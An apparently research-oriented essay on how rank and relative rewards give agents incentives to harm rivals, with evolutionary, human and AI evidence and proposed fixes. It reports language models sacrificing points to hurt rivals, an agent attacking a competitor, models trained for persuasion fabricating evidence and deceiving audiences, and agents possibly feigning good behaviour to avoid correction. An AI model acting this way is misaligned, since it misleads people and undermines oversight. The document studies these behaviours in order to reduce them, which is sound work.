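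In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent rewarded for its margin over a single opponent can gain by giving up most of its own score. Suppose it plays 200 rounds against "tit for tat", a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. With the usual payoffs, both score 600 if they cooperate throughout. If the agent always defects, it scores 204 and tit for tat scores 199. Defecting lowers the agent's score by 396 and its opponent's by 401, so the agent's margin rises by 5. If the agent were instead compared with the average of tit for tat and a third player whose score did not change, defecting would lower that average by only 200.5 and so reduce the agent's reward.

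### Ranks and zero-sum games

If the reward depends only on finishing place, harming a rival helps a player only when it improves that player's place, so close rivals are the most valuable targets. In the earlier example, players A, B, C and D have 100, 90, 10 and 0 points. B moves into first place by taking 11 points from A, but gains nothing by taking 9. D could take 50 points from A and still finish last, whereas the same attack would raise D's reward by 16.7 points if the reward were D's score minus the mean of the others' scores.

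Players rarely know the final scores in advance, so almost any harm to a rival has some chance of changing the ranking. In an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Oesterheld imagines a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which players can sometimes subtract 100 points from an opponent's score, undetected and without losing points themselves. A player rewarded for its points has no reason to do this, but one rewarded for its rank always does, even if it has to give up a small amount of its own score.

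Oesterheld guesses that the incentive to harm rivals matters little in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, but expects more opportunities in complex games. The incentive is also weaker in large tournaments, because a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. However, if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum.

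In a game that is zero-sum to begin with, such as chess, harming the opponent is the same as winning, so no move can be spiteful in the sense used here. Moves can be spiteful in a game that a designer has made zero-sum by subtracting scores. In the prisoner's dilemma match, for example, the defector's reward goes up by 5, while both players lose about 400 points they could have kept.

### The evolutionary version

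Biologists studied this incentive before AI researchers did. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*, Hamilton (1970) asked whether an animal would ever harm itself to harm another more. *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001) explains Hamilton's answer that natural selection can favour such behaviour if the victim is less likely than a random member of the population to share the attacker's genes, which biologists call *negative relatedness*. The attack then makes the attacker's genes more common, even if the attacker has fewer offspring.

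Hamilton thought this would seldom matter, and that many apparently spiteful acts were selfish. Some mosquito larvae, for example, kill their neighbours without eating them, but they do so just before becoming helpless pupae that those neighbours could eat. Foster and colleagues consider fire ants a real case of spite. Workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. The workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring by attacking.

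Small populations give players an incentive to harm others, even when they don't single out unrelated victims. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) studies strategies that resist replacement by mutants once everyone uses them. In a finite population, a player using such a strategy acts to raise its own payoff and lower its competitors', and this effect gets stronger as the population shrinks.

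A mutant spreads if it scores higher than the others, even if everyone scores badly. Suppose a mutant gives up 1 point to lower the score of one of its ten rivals by 50. The rivals' mean falls by 5, so the mutant ends up 4 points ahead of their mean. With 1,000 rivals, the mean would fall by only 0.05, so the mutant would fall behind and die out. Selection in a small population therefore works like a reward equal to an agent's own score minus the mean score of the others.

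Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, derive the same condition but argue that the harm is selfish rather than spiteful, because the attacker faces less competition and more of its own offspring survive. They apply this to animals that hold larger territories than they need. In their model, selection favours a territory size of 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a is the fertility lost per unit of territory. Halving the population therefore doubles the favoured size, but the owner benefits at any population size.

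Disagreement over whether an agent that harms a rival is spiteful or selfish is mostly about whether to measure the agent's own result in points or in reward. An agent rewarded for its lead over a rival gains reward if it gives up 5 points to make the rival lose 100. This is spiteful if we count points, but selfish if we count reward. An agent can therefore learn to harm its rivals without any preference for harm.

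### Sabotage in human tournaments

Experiments with people show that rank-based prizes can lead them to harm their rivals. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, hired 160 students for 20 sessions of eight. The students spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them, then counted each other's envelopes and rated the quality of the work from 0 to 1. A postal worker later assessed all the envelopes independently.

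Under piece rates, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the most productive student in each session received an extra $25. In one version, pay depended only on the experimenter's assessment. In the other, it depended on the average of assessments by the experimenter and the seven other students, so a student could keep a rival from winning the prize by undercounting the rival's envelopes or underrating their quality. The table shows averages per student.

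| Payment | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, students' assessments don't count | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, students' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The prize increased output when students couldn't affect each other's pay. When they could affect it, they credited each other with 2.0 fewer envelopes than the postal worker did, and output fell below the piece-rate level. Much of this drop came from students who expected unfair treatment. Only 60% in this version expected others to report their output correctly, and the drop in output disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations.

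The undercounting matched the incentives that rank rewards create. Students systematically undercounted envelopes only for peers who had made more than they had, and only when the count affected pay. According to the fitted model, they would count a peer who was four envelopes ahead as three ahead.

The students did not fully exploit the incentive. Reporting zero for every rival would have maximised a student's chance of winning, but only 9 of about 280 counts were zero. An artificial agent trained on the same reward might exploit it more fully, because it would lack human scruples about lying.

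Students also underrated each other by about one envelope in the tournament where underrating couldn't affect anyone's pay. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that this emotional response accounts for 47% of the sabotage in the other tournament, if the effects of emotion and strategy add up. The underrating would be evidence that competition brings out a spiteful preference, but the one-envelope difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

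In a laboratory experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) found that larger gaps between the winner's and loser's pay increased both effort and sabotage. Participants used the destructive option less when it was explicitly called "sabotage".

### From a reward for harm to a taste for it

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), worry that training could turn a spiteful incentive into a spiteful preference. They call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This includes wanting revenge for its own sake and wanting to harm a particular group. The part of their argument that concerns relative rewards has three premises:

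1. Selecting agents by relative performance rewards them for harming rivals.
2. An agent that values harm for itself scores well under such selection, so training may produce one.
3. The agent keeps this goal after training, including in situations where harm brings it no reward.

The premise that relative selection rewards harm has the best support. If only the top scorer survives, anything that lowers the other scores improves an agent's chances, and in the envelope experiment people responded to such an incentive. But the premise applies only where agents can harm each other with little loss to themselves. Most of the systems described so far trained on two-sided zero-sum games, where the only way to harm an opponent is to play better.

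Zero-sum games matter more for the premise about goals. An agent that wants to win at chess and one that wants its opponent to lose make the same moves and get the same reward, so training does not favour either. Macé and colleagues suggest that training on many zero-sum games could therefore push agents towards a general preference for harm. Training might equally produce an agent that wants a high score, or one that has habits that work in those games but nothing resembling a goal. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that the premise would fail if networks do not form goals that depend on what other agents want.

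Whether such a goal would persist is the least certain part of the argument. The case for it is that agents generally act to preserve their own preferences, which makes preferences more stable than other features of behaviour. Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how training shapes goals:

- If goals depend on the order in which an agent learns things, motives that helped it early on may harden into its final goals. To prevent spite, developers would have to predict which early motives training produces and how these combine later.
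- If the order hardly matters, the final goal depends on the reward and on which solutions networks find easiest to learn. Less competitive rewards would then help only if the agent actually adopts the goal it is trained on and applies it as intended in new situations. An agent with a different goal could behave well in training merely to avoid correction.

Relative rewards are only one of the proposed routes to spite, and removing them would leave the others open. A reputation for revenge can make others give way, so selection may favour agents that enjoy revenge. Agents may imitate people who retaliate at their own expense. Agents may also learn to threaten extreme punishments that nobody provokes during training, so training never corrects the excess.

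### Tests on language models

Several recent experiments show language models giving up points to harm a rival, or attacking one without being told to. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models choose between ways of allotting points to themselves and another model. One set of options was:

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
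| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

In one version of the game, a model that chooses D instead of A loses 6 points and its rival loses 13. Each model chose once without knowing its standing, again after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and a third time after seeing its rival's supposed choice. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that greatly reduced its rival's score, even when they lowered its own. In another version, Qwen-3-30B began cooperatively but, after an aggressive move, gave up four points to reduce its rival's score. Mistral-Small-3.2 cooperated throughout.

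The models behaved spitefully, but the cause is unclear. They had been trained on a great deal of human writing about rivalry, and the prompts drew attention to who was ahead. Retaliation after an aggressive move could also be an attempt to deter the next one.

Competitive wording in a prompt can by itself make models' language much more hostile or overcompetitive. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary debates between four leading models with debates in which the prompt said that only one debater would win and the losers would be removed. Another model scored the debaters' answers for hostile or overcompetitive language, such as insults, inflammatory appeals and exaggerated self-praise. On persuasive essays, the competitive prompt raised the score from 0.27 to 1.18, but the score was only 0.71 when a neutral judge also commented on the quality of the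 proposals after each round. On factual questions, the competitive prompt raised the score only from 0.07 to 0.19.

The same models produced both kinds of debate, so the prompt caused the difference, not a change in the models' values. Insulting a rival may also help a debater win, in which case the insult isn't spiteful.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents were instructed to pursue their own survival and reproduction. They received no instruction to attack others of their type, but one did so without provocation, reasoning that an agent of the same type was its most dangerous competitor. The victim never fought back, and a coalition of cooperative agents later eliminated the attacker. Because the attacker's stated reason was to remove a competitor, this case too is evidence of a perceived incentive rather than a desire to harm for its own sake.

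These experiments changed what the models were told, not how they were trained, so they can't test whether relative rewards create spiteful preferences. An experiment by El and Zou (2025), summarised in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), comes closer to testing this. Training models to compete for an audience's approval increased harmful behaviour, although the main concern there is deceptive messages to the audience, not attacks on rivals.

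A more direct test would be to train two sets of agents on the same game, one in which agents can harm rivals while losing few points themselves. Each agent in the first set would be rewarded with its own points, and each agent in the second with its own points minus the mean of the other players' points. Both sets would then play an unfamiliar game in which agents were rewarded only for their own points but could give up some of them to harm others. If only the agents trained on relative rewards kept harming others after learning that it lowered their own reward, this would be evidence that the incentive had become a preference.

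### Whether less spiteful agents would get worse deals

A spiteful preference can make an agent harder to take advantage of. Suppose two agents must divide 100 points. If they can't agree, they fight, which destroys 40 points and gives each an even chance of winning the other 60. Each agent gets an average of 30 points from fighting, so an agent that values only its own points accepts any offer above 30.

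Now suppose one agent also subtracts half its rival's points from its own. It values an offer of 40 at 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10 and a fight at 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 15, so it fights. It accepts only offers above about 43. If the rival knows this, it has to offer more to avoid a fight. Otherwise, its offer of 40 leads to a fight, and both get fewer points on average.

In evolutionary models, spite can lead to conflict, but it can also help fair strategies. Konrad and Morath (2015) found that selection in small groups produces players who reject a wider range of peaceful divisions in favour of violent conflict. In *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, fair and selfish strategies compete equally at first. Adding altruists gives selfish strategies an advantage, and adding spiteful players removes that advantage.

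Macé and colleagues accept that making an AI system less spiteful could get it worse deals from competitors. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know how spiteful a system is, or may have committed to a strategy regardless. They also think reducing spite matters most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. A worse deal for such a system is not necessarily a loss for people. Overall, they consider efforts to reduce spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

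The reply is convincing for single encounters between systems that can't inspect each other, but less so for repeated ones, where competitors can learn from the offers a system rejects. In repeated dealings, a system that isn't spiteful can still refuse bad offers to get better ones later. Developers have difficulty telling this apart from spite, since a spiteful system would turn down the same offers. Macé and colleagues say that reliable tests for the difference still need to be developed.

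### Changing the rewards and the games

Macé and colleagues propose several changes to training but don't test them. The simplest is to select agents on absolute performance. If an agent's reward is its own score, attacking a rival lowers that reward by c, so the agent has no incentive to attack unless it benefits in some other way.

Rewarding each agent only for its own points removes the incentive to lower rivals' scores only if the developer also avoids comparing agents when deciding which to keep. If the developer copies the top scorer after every round, agents that lowered their rivals' points are more likely to be copied. To avoid this, the developer could keep every agent that reaches a fixed score, or test each one separately against opponents outside the population. Neither change would stop an agent from harming others to take their resources, since taking them increases its own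 score.

Another proposal is to reward agents for others' success. Suppose the designer adds w times the mean of the other players' scores to the relative reward:

reward = own score − (1 − w) × mean of the others

An attack now raises the attacker's reward only if (1 − w)h/(n − 1) is greater than c. With 11 players and a harm of 100 points, the break-even value of c is 10 points when w is 0, 5 when w is 0.5, and zero when w is 1. When w is above 1, agents can increase their reward by helping others at their own expense.

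But weakening the subtraction can bring back the kind of collusion that OpenAI Five's developers wanted to prevent by subtracting the enemy team's reward. If every player collects 5 extra points, each player's reward now rises by 5w instead of staying the same. The subtraction discourages collusion but also creates the incentive to harm rivals, so a designer who weakens it has to watch for both.

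Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills without favouring spite. They make an exception for zero-sum games that serve a safety purpose, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. How much developers would lose by switching depends on whether suitable replacements exist. In SPIRAL and GameSmith, for example, the zero-sum games supplied both the training tasks and the opponents.

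Adding other games to training may be easier than removing zero-sum ones. In the *neuralFOMO* game, an agent rewarded for its own points does best by choosing option A, while one that prefers to harm its rival loses up to 6 points by choosing D. Rewarding agents for their own points in such games would penalise spite, which chess can't do because it is zero-sum. However, the agent might learn to avoid harm only in similar games.

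### Splitting the pool

Oesterheld proposes a way to keep rankings without the incentive to harm rivals. The organiser randomly divides the entrants into two groups, A and B. Entrants in group A play only those in group B, and the organiser ranks each group separately.

Suppose an entrant in group A gives up 1 point to make an opponent in group B lose 100. In an ordinary tournament, this might move the opponent below it in the ranking. In the split tournament, the two groups are ranked separately, so the attacker loses a point without lowering the scores of the 19 entrants it is ranked against. An entrant can improve its rank only by scoring more points itself.

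The same idea would have helped in the envelope experiment, where students assessed their competitors. Academic conferences face this problem when authors review rival papers. Oesterheld notes that conferences can avoid it by assigning reviewers to papers they don't compete with.

Splitting the entrants into two groups, with matches only between groups, gives less information about each entrant. With 40 entrants, each would normally play 39 opponents. After an even split, each plays the 20 in the other group, or 19 by Oesterheld's count. If opponents are a random sample of possible strategies, the uncertainty in an entrant's average score grows by about 40%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of opponents. This matters less in large tournaments, where each entrant still plays many opponents, but the incentive to harm a random opponent is also weaker there.

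Co-evolutionary algorithms with two populations already have this structure, and a developer could use it to train agents in games that aren't zero-sum. The incentive would return if the developer copied agents from one population to the other based on their scores, or picked a single winner from both.

Tournament organisers have less control, because prestige depends on what outsiders do with the results. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can run them in a full tournament and announce a new ranking. If the organiser publishes only scores, observers can still compare the two group winners. That comparison is unreliable in a small tournament, where the groups face different opponents, but it becomes fairer as the groups grow. Entrants who expect prestige from such a ranking once again have a reason to harm their opponents.

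The organiser could publish only each entrant's distance from the top of its group, which gives both winners a score of zero. But observers could still estimate the difference between the winners' original scores if similar programs entered both groups. If a program that always defects finishes 30 points behind the winner in group A and an identical one finishes 50 behind in group B, group B's winner probably scored about 20 points more. Publishing only the order would prevent this inference, but nobody could tell a near-tie from a large gap. Entrants would also have more reason to take risks, because a close second would earn less recognition.

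## Harm that comes as a by-product of winning

Oesterheld's split tournament removes the reward for lowering a rival's score, but an agent may still cause *by-product harm*, where its best move happens to hurt others. The agent would gain just as much if the move hurt nobody, whereas spiteful incentives reward the harm itself.

### Would the agent still do it?

To tell the two apart, ask whether the agent would still act this way if the victim's score did not count. Suppose a racing driver is stuck behind a rival and has three options:

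| Move | Seconds the driver gains | Seconds the rival loses | Reward for the lead | Reward for own time only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass cleanly | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Take a faster line and bump the rival | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Ram the rival | −1 | 20 | 19 | −1 |

A racing agent rewarded for its lead over its rival does best by ramming the rival. If only the agent's own time counts, ramming becomes the worst option, so the agent rammed because it was rewarded for the rival's lost time. But the best option is now to bump the rival, which is one second faster than passing cleanly. This harm is a by-product of going faster, so no change to how the rival's time counts will stop it. The designer has to penalize bumping or remove its speed advantage.

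The test concerns incentives, but an agent that has already learned to ram may keep ramming after the reward changes. Applying the test to a real system therefore means retraining the agent with the changed reward.

### Teaching a racing agent to overtake

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Even a small bump can make another driver lose control, so racing rules restrict contact. These rules are hard to turn into a reward because human stewards judge each incident in context.

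GT Sophy's basic reward was its progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall or skidding. With this reward, it learned to follow a fast opponent and collect progress rather than race it and risk a crash. The team therefore added a reward for each metre gained on a nearby opponent and an equal penalty for each metre lost.

The passing reward depends only on the distance between the cars. If an opponent goes from 5 metres ahead to 10 metres behind, GT Sophy is rewarded for gaining 15 metres, whether it drove past or knocked the opponent into a spin. Its collisions are therefore not a pure case of by-product harm, because the reward also rose when it slowed opponents down. Some collisions would probably happen anyway, since forcing a way through can be the fastest route round a corner. Wurman and colleagues trained a version without the passing reward, and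 it raced less well. They don't report whether it hit fewer cars, which would have applied the test directly.

### Too aggressive or too timid

The team first penalised GT Sophy according to its share of the blame for a collision. As the team modelled blame more precisely, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised every collision, whoever caused it. Hitting a car from behind added a penalty proportional to the square of the difference in speed.

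Collisions were particularly hard to avoid on Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, and raising the penalty for all of them made the agent very timid. This can happen in the example above if 10% of attempts at a clean pass end in accidental contact and every contact carries a penalty p. A clean pass is then worth 2 − 0.1p, so the agent does better by staying behind once p is above 20. If the reward depends only on the agent's own time, any penalty between about 1 and 20 makes a clean pass the best option. If it depends on the agent's lead, the penalty also has to deter ramming, and only values between about 19 and 20 work.

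The team solved this with an additional penalty for collisions that looked unsporting. On a straight, it applied if GT Sophy hit a car from behind or from the side. In a curve, it applied to any collision unless an opponent ran into the back of GT Sophy. This discouraged reckless driving without increasing the penalty for every accident.

The choice of opponents mattered too. GT Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive ones. Self-play left it unprepared for people, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would. An agent following them then runs into them and gets the penalty. In chess, by contrast, an opponent's mistake never hurts the player. The final training mixed agents from earlier experiments with the built-in drivers.

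To test the penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained versions of the agent with progressively fewer of them and raced each version against the finished agent, four cars a side. The fewer penalties an agent had trained with, the more aggressively it drove. Stewards and test drivers found every version with missing penalties much too unsportsmanlike.

In July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top drivers in time trials, where each car drives alone, but a team of four GT Sophy cars lost 86–70 to four of the world's best players. The developers then enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and training, and improved the mix of opponents. GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. In the Sarthe race, it received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

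GT Sophy could therefore win without driving much more roughly than people, though a single race is little evidence of how often it causes collisions. The result also can't be credited to the collision penalties alone, because much else changed between the matches. People chose the final version from thousands of saved ones, using collision counts and test drivers' opinions.

### Messages that compete for an audience

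By-product harm can fall on people who aren't competing. For example, a seller who wins a sale by lying harms the customer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news.

1. The model reads a real product description, candidate biography or news article and writes two messages based on it. The prompt tells it to stay faithful to the source.
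2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 audience members with different personas. Each comments on the two messages and chooses one.
3. The model trains to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. El and Zou call this rejection fine-tuning. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

They then had GPT-4o look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new items per task. The table shows the share of messages with each problem and, in brackets, the change from the untrained model.

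| Model and problem | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Qwen: populism in elections | 26.7% | 30.0% (+12%) | 29.9% (+12%) |
| Qwen: disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Qwen: unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| Qwen: disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
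| Llama: misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Llama: populism in elections | 23.0% | 24.5% (+6%) | 25.0% (+8%) |
| Llama: disinformation in elections | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Llama: unsafe encouragement on social media | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Llama: disinformation on social media | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

Some small differences look large when expressed as percentages. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57%, from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its social-media disinformation rose 189%, from about 17 to 49 posts, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's social-media disinformation fell from about 80 to 57 posts.

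"Disinformation" here means numbers that are not in the source. For example, one trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. This measure misses false claims that contain no numbers. The populism measure is based on charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which need not be false.

Harm also did not always rise with success. Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of contests against the untrained model after rejection fine-tuning and 50.5% after text feedback, so its extra misrepresentation came with almost no gain in win rate. Llama's social-media posts won more often after training although they contained less disinformation.

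The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs results from different runs, which makes the link between winning votes and spreading disinformation look tighter than it was. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation came from a Qwen run in which vote share rose by 2.4 percentage points.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 18%, and populism by an average of 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Qwen's social-media disinformation rose only with text feedback, and by less than in the first experiment, from 2.70% to 4.79%. The untrained Qwen model, which neither audience had influenced, scored 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, so differences of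 about one percentage point may be noise.

### Rivalry or persuasion

The harm in *Moloch's Bargain* counts as a by-product because the reward never included the audience's welfare. But El and Zou can't show that competition caused it. The competing messages were two drafts by the same model, and the study had no comparison group in which the audience rated one message at a time. If the audience likes invented details, a reward based on those individual ratings would encourage invention too.

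A later experiment suggests that rewarding persuasion is enough to cause harm, even without a rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, and its reward was essentially the rise in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

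When a juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

Fabricating information, misrepresenting evidence and pressuring the juror were all associated with larger shifts in belief, but so was logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training strengthened whichever tactics worked.

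This shows that training can increase dishonesty without rivalry. Rivalry may still add to the effect, and testing that would require training the same model on the same task with and without a competitor.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents with real rivals also became more deceptive. Two agents bid for a contract, and each knew its own true abilities, but the client saw only what they claimed. After a session, an agent rewrote its own instructions based on what had happened. Ying and colleagues tested six models, with explicit permission to deceive and with no instruction about deception. Even without permission, all six became more deceptive and won more often. For GPT-5 without permission, the share of turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%, and the share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%. Again, the experiment had no version without a competitor.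 The agents were also deceptive from the start, with at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-turn bids, so competition at most increased an existing tendency.

Selection can lower quality even when agents don't know what is rewarded. In one condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents came to use fewer tokens and give less accurate answers, although they had not been told the payment rule and received no feedback.

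### Prompts, penalties and truth checks

Telling models to be honest has had little lasting effect. El and Zou's prompts already asked for faithful messages. Wei and colleagues went further by defining 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable strategies for their prosecutors. Before training, these definitions reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per case by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Having the models imitate honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 45% and 16%. But once the models trained on the juror's belief alone, they quickly returned to unacceptable strategies. Some listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

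Ying and colleagues had some agents aim for honesty when rewriting their own instructions. Deception then appeared in only about 40% of turns, and one model, Gemini, still won every contract. However, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four when they revised their instructions freely. Ying and colleagues interpret this as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so the agents made more of these claims in fewer turns.

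Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues used a judge model to detect unacceptable strategies and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind that appeared. The juror's belief ranges from 0 to 1, so inventing evidence increased the prosecutor's reward only if it raised that belief by more than 0.3. The penalty applied only once per kind, though, so a prosecutor that had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without further penalty.

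The table shows the results after 200 training steps. All the models also had the list of strategies in their prompts.

| Model and training | Change in unacceptable strategies | Change in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, penalty only | −57% | +27% |
| 4 billion parameters, honest examples and penalty | −72% | +31% |
| 8 billion parameters, penalty only | −55% | +26% |
| 8 billion parameters, honest examples and penalty | −61% | +49% |

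Without penalties or guidance, persuasiveness rose by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so honesty substantially reduced the gain. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The same judge model measured the results, so some of the improvement may only be apparent, because the judge misses some distortions.

As training continued, the prosecutors became worse at recognising invented claims, which suggests that some inventions were errors rather than deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues therefore trained them to tell real evidence from invented evidence. With this training alone, the prosecutors became almost perfect at telling the two apart but used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

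Markets can also make dishonesty costly after the sale. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tests the effect of adding warrants, a form of guarantee, to simulated markets in which sellers otherwise have only a reputation to protect. With warrants, deception fell almost to zero when sellers faced higher fees or financial distress, and both sellers' profits and buyers' welfare were higher. But in a price war, sellers deceived buyers about as often with warrants as without.
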